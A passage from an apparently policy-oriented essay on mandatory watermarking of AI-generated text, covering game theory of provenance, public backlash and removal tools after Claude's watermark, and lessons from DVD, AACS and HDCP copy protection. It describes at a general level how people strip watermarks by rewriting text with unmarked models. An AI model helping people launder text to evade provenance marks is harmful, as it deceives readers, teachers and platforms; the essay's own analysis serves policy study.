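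A law can also let each party know what to expect of the others. For weakest-link goods, Varian recommends a standard of due care, under which a party pays for a failure only if its effort fell below a set level. Making every party pay for every failure does not generally produce the right effort. A known standard gives all parties the same level to aim for, which helps them settle on a good equilibrium when many are possible. The AI Act's marking requirement resembles such a standard, but it sets no minimum detection rate, so companies still have to guess how much the others will do.

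Coordination gets harder as the number of players grows. Grossklags and colleagues calculate that with more players, even a small chance that any one of them defects is enough to bring protection down, and the players turn to insurance. If each of 100 developers has an independent 2% chance of releasing a capable model without a mark, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Cornes and Hartley find a similar effect as their formula for the public good approaches the minimum contribution. When n players contribute equally, an extra unit from one of them raises the good by only 1/n of a unit, so each has less reason to go first as n grows. In one version of their example, all players give half their income in the best equilibrium, but with ten players the formula leads to an equilibrium in which each gives an eleventh.

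If provenance is only a weaker-link good, one gap does less damage, but contributors are again tempted to leave the work to others. Arce and Sandler illustrate this with a game in which two countries can each contribute nothing, one unit or two. If both contribute two units, each has a net gain of 4, but this is unstable because either country can raise its net gain to 4.5 by cutting back to one unit. In equilibrium, one country contributes one unit for a net gain of 1, and the other contributes nothing for a net gain of 3. For watermarks, this would mean that a few large companies mark their text while the rest mark nothing and still benefit from readers' greater trust.

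### Paying the weakest contributor

On Anarchia, a rich islander whose neighbour cannot afford a higher dyke does better to pay for raising the neighbour's dyke than to raise their own. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) studies such payments in a two-stage game where countries can first give each other money and then each decide how much to contribute. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) uses a version of the game that makes it easy to see why a selfish donor would pay.

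Suppose a rich country has an income of 90 and a poor one 10, and each would like to spend half its income on the good. The poor country spends 5. The rich one matches that and keeps 85, because spending more would achieve nothing. If the rich country first gives the poor one about 23, each can spend about 17 on the good. The rich country then keeps only 50, but it is about 40% better off by the model's measure of welfare. It gains by giving whenever the poor country has less than a third of their combined income.

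The donor can pay for the dyke directly instead of giving money. Lei and colleagues had students play the game with incomes for which the two kinds of aid are equally good in theory. Giving money produced more of the good when incomes were 6.25 and 3.75, while paying for it directly produced more when they were 8.25 and 1.75. Players generally provided too little of the good under either arrangement.

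Applied to watermarks, the theory implies that companies that already mark their text should help small open-weight developers do the same. They could offer money, or train a durable mark into the small developer's model before release. If the aim is to make unmarked text trustworthy, this is a more promising use of the next million euros than improving Claude's watermark further. It would help only with models that haven't been released yet, and only if cost is what stops the small developer from marking them.

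### Developers who do not want it

The last two parts rest on the assumption that the weakest contributor values the good. The islander with the low dyke wants to stay dry, but a developer of open-weight models may not want reliable provenance. It may find that users prefer a model that leaves no trace, or it may object on principle to tracing what people write. A government that finances a model may want untraceable text for its own purposes.

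In Varian's terms, v is then zero or negative for that developer, so its preferred level of effort is zero. The only remaining equilibrium is one in which the good does not exist. Trust, communication and a clear standard cannot change this, because they help players choose among equilibria. Gifts also fail, because the developer can spend the money on something else, or accept free help and still release an unmarked version. Other companies would have to pay the developer on condition that it releases no unmarked model, and such an offer might attract newcomers who threaten to release one.

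Fines can change v by giving a developer a reason to mark text even if it has no interest in provenance for its own sake. But the weakest link will then be whoever the law does not reach, including developers who publish only weights, because the AI Act exempts components. Treaty and coalition theory deals with whether states could agree on something stricter.

An islander can raise a low dyke next year and make the whole island safer from then on, but copies of an unmarked model that have already been downloaded stay unmarked. As long as those copies rewrite text well enough, the minimum stays at zero, even if every developer supports marking tomorrow.

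If assurance of human authorship were the only good, the theory would predict that developers stop voluntary marking, because they would be matching a contribution of zero. Google began marking Gemini's text two years before the European duty applied, which is some evidence that it valued being able to recognise marked text even while other models left no mark.

Premise 4 therefore holds for readers who need assurance against people determined to hide their use of AI and have no other way to get it. Marks on commercial models cannot provide that assurance while a capable unmarked model is available. For the editor with a mixed pile of 1,000 texts, the damage depends on how many of the marked texts people launder. If they launder 20%, about 30% of unflagged texts are AI-written. They would have to launder more than half before that share reached 40%.

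## Who evades the mark and what the mandate still achieves

Premise 5 is that people who pass off machine text as human will use unmarked models to evade the mark. Some of these people never think about the mark. Others dislike it and would remove it if that took one click. Those set on deceiving will install a second model if they have to, so the premise holds for them. It is doubtful for a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer ten minutes before a deadline.

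The share of texts laundered depends on how many users launder and how much each of them publishes, and a content farm publishes far more than a student does. If 1% of users launder their texts through a second model, and each publishes 100 times as many texts as any other user, about half of all texts will have been laundered.

### How many people want the mark gone

Most of the evidence comes from August 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues call the reaction the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. Within days, Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, published a free program called Watermarks Remover. It had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Six days later it had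 more than 15,000, according to Dellinger's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark* (2026).

A star is only a bookmark, and many people starred the program before it could rewrite text. On 13 August, Meyer acknowledged that the rewriting feature still did not work. The program could strip metadata and hidden characters, but Claude's watermark uses neither in plain text. Thousands of people had therefore bookmarked a tool that could not remove the mark, which looks more like curiosity or protest than regular use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* that a later version did rewrite text, but without guaranteeing that this would remove the mark. Stanciuc also reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week, but that increase is hard to interpret without the number of searches.

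The closest thing to a usage figure is for MarkScrub, a remover made for Claude. It went from no users to 8,500 in a day, according to the Taiwanese news report *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識* (林, 2026). This shows demand for a one-click tool, but not how many people used it again after trying it.

Nobody had published evidence that any of these removers worked. Because Anthropic restricts access to its detector, users cannot easily tell a good remover from a useless one. Some people will have paid for or installed a remover that left the mark in place, and a detector would still find the mark in their text.

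Other people will remove the mark without meaning to. Services that reword AI text to fool detection software existed before Claude's watermark, and a student who already uses one may erase the watermark as a side effect. An office worker who rewrites a quarter of a draft because it sounds wrong may also erase it. The share of texts that lose their mark will therefore be larger than the share of people who set out to remove it.

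### Moving to a model without a mark

Someone who dislikes the watermark can also stop using Claude. Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Business Insider interviewed four of them. One, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and was paying for a plan that starts at $100 a month, said he was moving to Grok and the coding tool Cursor, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Another customer, who feared contract penalties if clients found the mark in delivered code, chose Chinese providers, according to Komersant's *Paying users are abandoning Anthropic Claude due to the appearance of “watermarks”*.

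Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reasonably concludes that there was a backlash but no evidence of material losses. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* adds that people often announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and that some of these users also gave unrelated reasons. However, Anthropic made its statement within a week of the announcement, and it does not show whether customers left at renewal or kept Claude but used another model for work they wanted unmarked.

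By 2024 OpenAI had a working text watermark but had chosen not to release it. It said at the time that people could easily defeat the mark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that marking could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The Wall Street Journal's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Seetharaman and Barnum, 2024) also reported a commercial reason. In an OpenAI survey from April 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. A separate survey that OpenAI commissioned found that people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one.

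Claude's users faced much the same situation in August 2026, because ChatGPT's text was still unmarked. If 30% of them had cancelled, Anthropic would have noticed. The comparison is rough, because using a product less is easier than cancelling it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have different customers. Still, it suggests that survey respondents overstate how much a watermark would change their behavior.

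OpenAI has since limited the commercial risk by marking ordinary users' text only in the EU, as Southern reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). A Claude subscriber in Chicago who wants unmarked text can therefore switch to ChatGPT and lose little quality. For many people outside Europe, switching is more convenient than running an open-weight model on a laptop. Governments could narrow this gap by extending the mandate to other countries.

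### Honest writers whose text carries the mark

Villarroya was worried about text he had written himself and only had Claude translate or correct. Many people use chatbots this way. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change text the user supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

Proofreading leaves almost no mark, whereas a translation carries the full one. Between these extremes, the length of the document matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a fully marked text had 65% favoured tokens, compared with 50% in an unmarked one. If Claude composed only a share a of a text with T tokens, the typical score is

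z = 0.3 × a × √T

The table shows how much of a text Claude would have to write before the typical score reached the threshold.

| Length of text | 1% false-positive rate (z = 2.3) | Strict threshold (z = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 39% | 67% |
| 2,000 tokens | 17% | 30% |
| 10,000 tokens | 8% | 13% |

A person who lets Claude redraft one paragraph of a short letter is unlikely to trigger the detector, but a researcher who lets it redraft every tenth paragraph of a long report might. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* notes that quoted passages can also carry the mark into another document. The false-positive rate does not cover these cases because it applies only to text with no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how often detectors flag human writing that a model has edited, and a person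 who disputes a result has to rely on the company's own detector.

Readers may also infer too much from a positive result. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them. Participants tended to assume that AI had done all the work. Meyer similarly objects that watermarking "treats authorship as a binary thing".

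Mandates burden users unevenly. A native English speaker who has Claude correct commas gets back text with almost no mark, while someone who writes in Polish and has Claude translate the result gets fully marked text. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that mandates will do the most harm to people who use these tools properly. He is right about who will be harmed most, because an honest user has no reason to remove the mark. How much they are harmed depends on what employers, universities and clients do when a detector finds the mark.

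Anthropic could use the AI Act's exemption for translations to avoid marking translators' work, but anyone could then remove the mark from text Claude wrote by asking Claude to translate it into German and back.

### Purposes that survive partial coverage

In the Brookings Institution report *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) argues that a realistic mandate would make evasion hard enough that a detector can identify most AI-generated text. Watermarks would mainly help manage the output of popular commercial models. They would be of limited use in high-stakes settings that call for quick decisions, such as responding to misinformation during an election, because malicious users can pick an unmarked model.

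Srinivasan assumed that evasion takes some technical sophistication. Free browser-based removal tools have weakened that assumption since 2024, although it is unclear how well they work. The rest of the argument depends on the mandate's purpose, especially on whether the people who produce the text have any reason to hide its origin.

**Filtering training data.** AI developers want to keep machine text out of their training data because too much of it can make new models worse. Hardly anyone removes the mark from an article to get it into a training set, and a false positive only discards one human-written document. Suppose that 30% of the documents in a collection are AI-written, 90% of those came from marked models, and people removed the mark from a tenth of the marked ones. Filtering with a detector that finds 60% of intact marks would reduce the AI share to about 18%. The obstacle is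 that developers need access to their competitors' detectors.

**Estimating how much AI text circulates.** A researcher needs only totals, so mistakes about individual texts matter less. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written, the detector flags 33%. It finds 80% of intact marks and wrongly flags 1% of other texts, so the researcher can correct for its errors:

(0.33 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 40.5%

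The share of texts with an intact mark gives a minimum estimate of the true AI share, which is 50% in this example. The estimate is less reliable for tracking trends. If the proportion of marked texts that people laundered to remove the mark rose from 10% to 50%, the estimate would fall to 22.5%. AI writing would seem to have declined by almost half, even though only the amount of laundering had changed.

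A social network or online shop could automatically label marked posts, which would catch people who paste AI text without thinking. But many reviews and comments fall below the Code of Practice's 200-token cutoff, roughly 150 words. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the platform would wrongly label 10,000 of every million posts written without AI.

A Chinese newspaper's test with images shows how labelling can work on careless users but fail on those who use removal tools. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes how reporters posted AI-generated pictures of handmade jewellery on several platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform labelled the untouched pictures within ten minutes. After the reporters ran the same pictures through removal tools, the labels disappeared, and the invented jewellery brand attracted followers and questions about how to buy.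 Such tools are sold, mostly for 1 to 10 yuan (less than €1.50), although Chinese rules forbid supplying them.

Experts told the newspaper that platforms rely on quick metadata checks because examining every image in depth would cost too much. Scoring text for a watermark costs much less, so a platform's difficulty with text would be getting access to every provider's detector.

**Coursework.** A watermark may deter students who would paste in an answer but wouldn't bother to disguise it. But it becomes weaker evidence against any individual as laundering spreads. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay. Claude wrote 50 of the essays, which breaks the rules, and translated another 50 from the students' own language, which the rules allow. If no one laundered their essay, the same detector as before would flag about 40 cheats, 40 students who used Claude for translation and 9 who used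 no AI. If 90% of the cheats laundered theirs, it would flag about 4 cheats and the same 49 innocent students.

A positive result can justify asking a student for drafts or a conversation about the essay, but a university should not punish anyone on that basis alone.

The mandate achieves least against fraud. Scam messages are often short, which makes a mark harder to detect, and their recipients have no detector. Scammers also stand to gain enough to justify using a second model to remove the mark. If a mark survived, investigators could trace the text to the company whose model produced it, but not to the customer, because Anthropic and the published SynthID-Text method put no user-identifying information in the watermark. A mail provider could use marks as one signal among several in a spam filter, but many legitimate businesses also write their emails with AI.

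**Influence operations.** A state-backed propaganda office can run its own unmarked model, so premise 5 holds for any office that takes care, but not all of them do. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes networks that used its models to write political posts, and some operators published the model's refusal messages by mistake. People who paste a refusal without reading it will probably also leave a watermark in. Investigators could use such lapses to connect accounts, but voters would be unwise to rely on them. Srinivasan also mentions the view that the difficulty of distributing disinformation limits it more than the difficulty of writing it. If so, even a perfect watermark would leave much of the problem unsolved.

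### Whether unmarked text gains false credibility

A partly effective mandate could do harm if readers trust unmarked text more than before. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that these tools may create false confidence in whatever passes as genuine. The best evidence for this concern comes from research on fact-checking labels. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether warnings on some false headlines make unlabeled ones more believable.

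In the first experiment, 5,271 people judged the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but raised belief in those that did not. A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and added a group that also saw some true headlines stamped as true. The table gives the proportion of false headlines that participants would consider sharing.

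| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a label |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, and "true" stamps on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

With warnings alone, people became more willing to share unlabelled false headlines. If the rates in the second row always held, labelling fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the total number shared. Those rates probably would not hold at such low coverage, because people would infer less from a missing label when labels are rare.

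The "true" stamps removed the effect because participants could no longer assume that someone had checked the unlabelled headlines and found them accurate. The equivalent here would be a stamp certifying that a person wrote the text, which no watermark can provide. Readers on a platform that labels marked text are therefore in the same position as the second group.

The effect of AI labels may still be smaller. "AI-generated" is a weaker criticism than "false", and in Altay and Gilardi's experiments it reduced perceived accuracy only about a third as much. Readers also cannot see a watermark, so they will draw no conclusion from its absence unless a platform or a detector reports the result. The risk comes from public labels rather than from training filters or statistical estimates. People who launder their text gain most from it, because their text appears without a label among posts that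 have one. A platform could reduce the risk by telling readers that unlabelled posts may also be AI-written, though Pennycook and colleagues did not test such a notice.

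## The record of copy protection for films and music

Film studios and record companies have long sold their work under copy protection that one person could break for everyone else. The protection on DVDs was broken in 1999, but DVDs did not fail as a business soon afterward. One gap therefore does not always ruin such a system, as it would for provenance under premise 4. People still disagree about why DVDs survived.

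### DVD encryption and DeCSS

Film studios hesitated to release films in digital form because a digital copy loses no quality and anyone can send it around the world. In 1996, electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for the studios. CSS encrypts the film on a DVD, and only a player with the right keys can decrypt it. Manufacturers received the keys under a licence that required them to keep the keys secret. A licensed player shows the film but gives the viewer no way to copy it.

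The protection lasted about two years after the first DVDs went on sale. In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. According to the US appeals court ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), he was apparently trying to make a player for Linux computers, which had no licensed one. His program, DeCSS, saved a film to the hard drive as an ordinary file of practically the same quality.

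Hundreds of websites began posting DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused. In January 2000, eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers and had put the program on its website. When a judge ordered him to remove it, he complied but kept linking to other sites that had it. After a trial, the judge banned the links too. The judge acknowledged that DeCSS was still widely available and that the evidence linking it to piracy was only indirect, but hoped the ruling would deter others. An appeals court upheld the ban in November 2001, but the program remained on the internet.

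### What section 1201 forbids

The studios sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. It is an anti-circumvention rule, meaning that it forbids people to remove a technical protection or to supply tools made for removing it. The statute, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, treats users and suppliers differently:

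- **Users** may not circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD.
- **Suppliers** may not offer tools for circumventing such a measure, or one that protects a copyright owner's rights, for example by preventing copying. The ban applies if the tool's main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention.

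Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of certain kinds of work from the ban on breaking copy protection if the ban would hinder lawful uses. The exemption does not cover suppliers, so a user may be allowed to break a protection but have no lawful way to get the program needed to do it.

A copy protection measure does not have to be strong to count as "effective" under the statute. It only has to require, when it works normally, a key or process that the copyright owner has authorised. The trial judge therefore rejected the argument from Corley's side that CSS was not effective because Johansen had broken it so easily. In the AI Act, by contrast, "effective" describes how well a mark has to work.

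Section 1201 does not seem to prohibit removing a text watermark, because a watermark neither controls access to a text nor prevents copying. A legislature could write a similar rule for provenance, and the promise in the EU's Code of Practice not to supply circumvention tools already resembles Section 1201's ban on supplying them. Like that promise, such a rule would cover products sold as watermark removers but not general chat models. DeCSS was much easier to ban because it only decrypted DVDs.

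### A hidden mark in music

The closest precedent for marking text is the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies that wanted to hide inaudible marks in recordings. It is a closer match than CSS, which encrypted films, because a watermark only labels a work. Music players that followed SDMI's rules would check for the mark and refuse a marked song if someone had compressed it, as people did to share songs online.

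In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to break six of its technologies, four of them watermarks, in about three weeks. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. They had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked, but contestants could check online whether an attempt had succeeded. Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* (2001) that their team, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, defeated all four. Whether the altered songs would satisfy expert listeners remained in dispute.

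The team had two advantages that people laundering text lack. They could compare the marked and unmarked versions of a song, and they could query the detector repeatedly. A chatbot's answer has no unmarked version to compare, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors. But launderers need neither advantage, because the second model replaces the words without having to find the mark. Text is harder to protect than music was in this respect, because no machine in 2000 could perform a song again so that it sounded the same.

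The legal dispute that followed was about publishing the results. SDMI offered successful contestants a small payment if they kept their methods secret, but Felten's team declined. On 9 April 2001, a lawyer for SDMI wrote that disclosure could expose the team to action under the DMCA, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. Felten (2001) withdrew the paper from a conference in Pittsburgh on 26 April, in a statement with the same title as the paper, *Reading Between the Lines*. By then someone had leaked the letter, and a website had posted the whole paper.

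The researchers went to court to establish their right to publish. RIAA and SDMI (2001), the record companies' association and the consortium, replied in a June letter to the judge that they had repeatedly said they did not intend to sue. The team presented the paper in August, and IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory. The judge dismissed the case in November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) explains that the researchers did not appeal because the government and the industry had assured them that such threats would not recur. The researchers would have preferred an enforceable ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* notes that the episode produced no definitive interpretation of the Act.

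The threat delayed a paper by about four months and did not make the watermarks stronger. Section 1201 has an exception for encryption research, but researchers must meet several conditions, including trying in good faith to get permission first. A rule against removing text watermarks would need a clearer exception, because most of what outsiders know about how well these watermarks survive rewriting comes from researchers who tried to remove them.

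### Revoking a broken key

The designers of AACS, the encryption on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, expected people to extract keys from players and planned a response called revocation. Once disc producers know which player's keys have leaked, they can encrypt new discs so that those keys no longer open them. The leaked keys still open discs already sold, because nobody can change the data on those discs.

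In early 2007, a forum member called Arnezami published a key that apparently opened every HD-DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market. The first discs designed to resist it took about three months to arrive, partly because player manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice. Days before those discs officially went on sale, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to open them. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* infers that SlySoft had extracted a key from another player and held it back until the published key stopped working.

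Revocation can backfire. Suppose an attacker has secretly broken a player and releases a few films a week. If the authority revokes that player's keys, the attacker has no further reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every older disc. The authority may do better to tolerate the few stolen films.

A simple model in Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimates what revocation is worth. Let C be the average time attackers need to break another player, and L the period in which a disc earns most of its money. Of the extra revenue that unbreakable protection would bring, the studios keep roughly

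C / (C + L)

If attackers need three weeks and a disc sells for six months, the studios keep about 10%. If the two periods are reversed, they keep about 90%. The post's guess was that attackers would need weeks and discs would sell for months, which would be bad for AACS.

A reader objected in the comments that the formula makes CSS worthless, since anyone could break it at once, yet the studios evidently still valued it. The formula leaves out the trouble of finding and using a copying program, which is enough to deter most people. Hamamoto's description of the text watermark as a speed bump also relies on inconvenience deterring most people.

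Revoking device keys does not help if the master key used to generate them becomes public. This happened to HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a television and checks that both devices are licensed. In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001), Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned that an attacker with about 40 suitable pairs of device keys could work out the master key. In September 2010, someone posted the master key online. The speaker's summary of *The master key*, a 2024 talk at the hacker conference 38C3, describes deriving the key from public sources and cheap hardware, although people often call the incident a leak.

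After the HDCP master key leaked, anyone could generate keys as valid as those in a licensed device. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reports that Intel, whose subsidiary licenses HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine and threatened legal action against makers of unlicensed devices. Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, called HDCP "a dead letter" as security but expected large manufacturers to keep licensing it. In his view, it had always done more to shape the electronics market than to stop copying. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, relayed the view that this break might not spread piracy as quickly as DeCSS had, because copying seemed to require special hardware. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) explains that the replacement, HDCP version 2, uses standard encryption.

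Revoking keys works much better for satellite television than for discs. Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, points out that a broadcaster has no existing discs to make unplayable and can send new hardware to its paying subscribers. A pirate decoder needs a working key for future programmes, so the broadcaster can block it by revoking its key.

Nobody can cut off a rewriting model in this way, because it needs only readable text, which the person removing the mark already has. Even if Anthropic changed its secret key every day, a model on a laptop would still be able to rewrite Claude's articles.

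### The darknet argument

Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), gave the general case against copy protection. All four worked at Microsoft, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They use "darknet" for the networks and technologies through which people share digital content, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. Their argument has three premises:

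1. Some users will get hold of any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If these assumptions hold, copy protection cannot stop a popular film from spreading. Once one expert breaks the protection, or someone copies the film before the studio protects it, everyone else can download the unprotected copy without knowing anything about encryption.

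The first premise has held up well, since attackers broke CSS, AACS and HDCP. The second requires only a few people to share. Biddle and colleagues cite measurements of the file-sharing network Gnutella, in which a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files. Those computers were enough to serve everyone else, but relying on so few also left copyright owners with fewer people to pursue. Copyright owners had already shut down Napster, an earlier service, by suing over its central index.

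The third premise was not yet true for films. Most people still had 56-kilobit modems, which would take about 28 hours to download a film compressed to 700 megabytes. Biddle and colleagues therefore thought that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film when they could rent it legally for a few dollars.

Summaries of the argument tend to omit their concession that even a weak system is "highly effective" if people share only within small, isolated groups. Protection is useless if copies reach everyone instantly, so the damage from a break depends on how easily its results spread. Open-weight models spread very easily. At 100 megabits per second, a 4-gigabyte rewriting model downloads in about five minutes, from a public website and with the developer's permission.

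Biddle and colleagues were especially scornful of plans to put watermark detectors in music and video players. They expected simple changes to strip the marks, an objection that also applies to text, but two of their other objections don't. They expected attackers to extract the secret key from the detectors in every player, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep control of their detectors. They also pointed out that a detector makes a player less useful to its owner, so manufacturers would install one only if the law forced them to, whereas an editor who checks an article wants the detector to work.

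### Whether protection helped sales

Defenders of copy protection can point to the DVD, which Biddle and colleagues say succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", even though DeCSS, a program that breaks the DVD's CSS encryption, had been available for most of the time DVDs had been on sale. They argue that CSS still stopped casual copying, because licensed players had no copy button and most people never looked for a program that could copy discs.

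Copy protection also made copyright owners willing to sell their work in digital form. The studios would not release films digitally until they had CSS, and the big record companies at first would not sell through online shops such as Apple's iTunes without digital rights management (DRM), software that limits what buyers can do with a file. Without copy protection, buyers might have waited longer for legal digital films and music.

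The rival explanation is that people bought DVDs and downloads because they were convenient and reasonably priced. DivX, a rental scheme for films on disc, was also protected but failed because of its terms, its cost or its competition, so protection cannot explain why DVDs did better. Biddle and colleagues went further and predicted that sellers would probably earn more without protection, since a locked song is worth less to a buyer than a free copy that plays anywhere.

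The record company EMI removed DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007, but the other three major record companies did not finish doing so until April 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Laurina Zhang, 2014) used this gap to compare EMI's albums with similar ones from its competitors, in a sample of 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10%, close to the increase that EMI's head of digital operations recalled. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30%, while sales of the best-selling albums did not increase.

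Zhang attributes the better sales to people discovering unfamiliar music through sharing. If that is right, an artist's albums for other companies should also have sold better once the artist's EMI albums had no DRM, even though the others still had it, and the less popular ones did.

EMI chose to remove DRM, so something else about the company could explain part of the estimated rise, although its sales had not been growing faster than the other companies' beforehand. The other companies also began selling some unprotected songs through Amazon in late 2007, which would make the estimate too low.

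The study fairly clearly refutes the idea that removing DRM from downloads would ruin legal sales. It is weaker evidence about protection that people cannot easily avoid, because anyone could already copy a song from a CD, so DRM on downloads kept few songs off file-sharing networks. For the same reason, the fall in US music sales from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009 is poor evidence for or against DRM. The industry blames piracy for the fall. Most of the studies Zhang reviews find that file sharing displaced some sales, but several that measured file sharing directly found no significant effect.

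It is therefore unclear how much CSS contributed to the DVD's success. But the evidence does show that a market can thrive for years after someone breaks its copy protection, as long as most customers have other reasons to stay with the legal product. Some Claude users similarly have a reason to keep the watermark, because keeping it takes no effort, although those outside Europe can avoid it by switching to ChatGPT.

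Copy protection had the benefit of reassuring copyright owners, but this benefit does not carry over to watermarks on AI-generated text. Studios that overestimated CSS, the encryption on DVDs, released films that probably sold well anyway. Readers may trust a machine-written article because it has no watermark if they overestimate how reliable watermarks are.

### Copying a film and laundering a text

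Once one person has decrypted a film, a million others can watch the same copy. But if a million students each get a different essay from Claude, each essay has to be rewritten to remove the watermark, and many careless students won't do that. This makes the text watermark more resistant to casual evasion than the darknet argument suggests.

The difference is smaller for people who produce text in bulk. Their counterpart to DeCSS is a rewriting model, which works on every text once they have downloaded it. A content farm can run the model automatically on Claude's output before publishing, so removing the mark from ten thousand articles takes no more effort than removing it from ten. Websites that rewrite text at the click of a button are much the same convenience for everyone else.

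Pirated films are also easier to find than AI-generated text whose mark has been removed. A decrypted film is still recognisably the same film, so its owner can search for copies online and demand their removal. Once an article's mark is gone, it looks like any other article, and even its publisher may not know it ever had one. Nobody can compile a list of such articles to take down.

Above all, film and music companies lost money when copy protection failed and were willing to pay lawyers. The studios sued Corley, and the record companies sued file-sharing services and thousands of individual users. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2005, the file-sharing company Grokster had to close its service and pay the industry $50 million.

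Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to defend a text watermark. Anthropic loses no sale when a customer removes the mark from an article, because the customer has already paid for the text, and some customers would prefer no mark. Deceived readers each lose a little and seldom find out. This leaves enforcement mainly to public authorities, who can impose only low fines on a small company that runs a watermark-removal site.

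## The record of device mandates: recorders, the broadcast flag and banknotes

Film studios used licences to control how DVD players worked, and sued people who broke the rules. A legislature can go further and require every manufacturer to build devices that recognise a mark and act on it. The United States has tried this with audio recorders, video recorders and television receivers. The European marking mandate requires AI providers to add a mark but does not require any device to respond to it. The success of both kinds of law depends on whether people can get an equally good tool that does not follow the rule, such as a rewriting model that adds no mark or a television receiver that does not respond to the copy code.

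### Audio and video recorders

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 settled a dispute over digital tape, which let people make endless perfect copies of copies. It required digital audio recorders sold to consumers to use the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. When a recorder with this system detects a code in the incoming digital signal that identifies a copyrighted original, it makes the copy and marks it as a copy. A recorder that detects that mark does not copy the recording again. People could therefore tape a CD as often as they liked, but their friends could not duplicate the tapes digitally.

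Under the Act, manufacturers paid a royalty on recorders and blank media, and in exchange consumers could no longer be sued for copying music noncommercially with these machines. Manufacturers complied, but the duty covered only devices designed or marketed mainly for making private audio copies, which left out general-purpose computers. In 1999, in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia*, a federal appeals court held that an early portable MP3 player was also outside the Act because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. By then a computer could copy a CD, compress the songs and send them to strangers without checking any code, and copying moved to computers from tape decks that still complied with the Act.

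Section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is a narrower mandate. Since April 2000 it has required new VHS recorders, and most other new analogue consumer cassette recorders, to respond to a copy-control technique from the company Macrovision. A recorder has a circuit called automatic gain control, which adjusts to the strength of the incoming signal. A protected tape carries extra pulses in a part of the signal that a television does not display. The pulses make the circuit adjust incorrectly, so the copy fades and flickers while the original plays normally.

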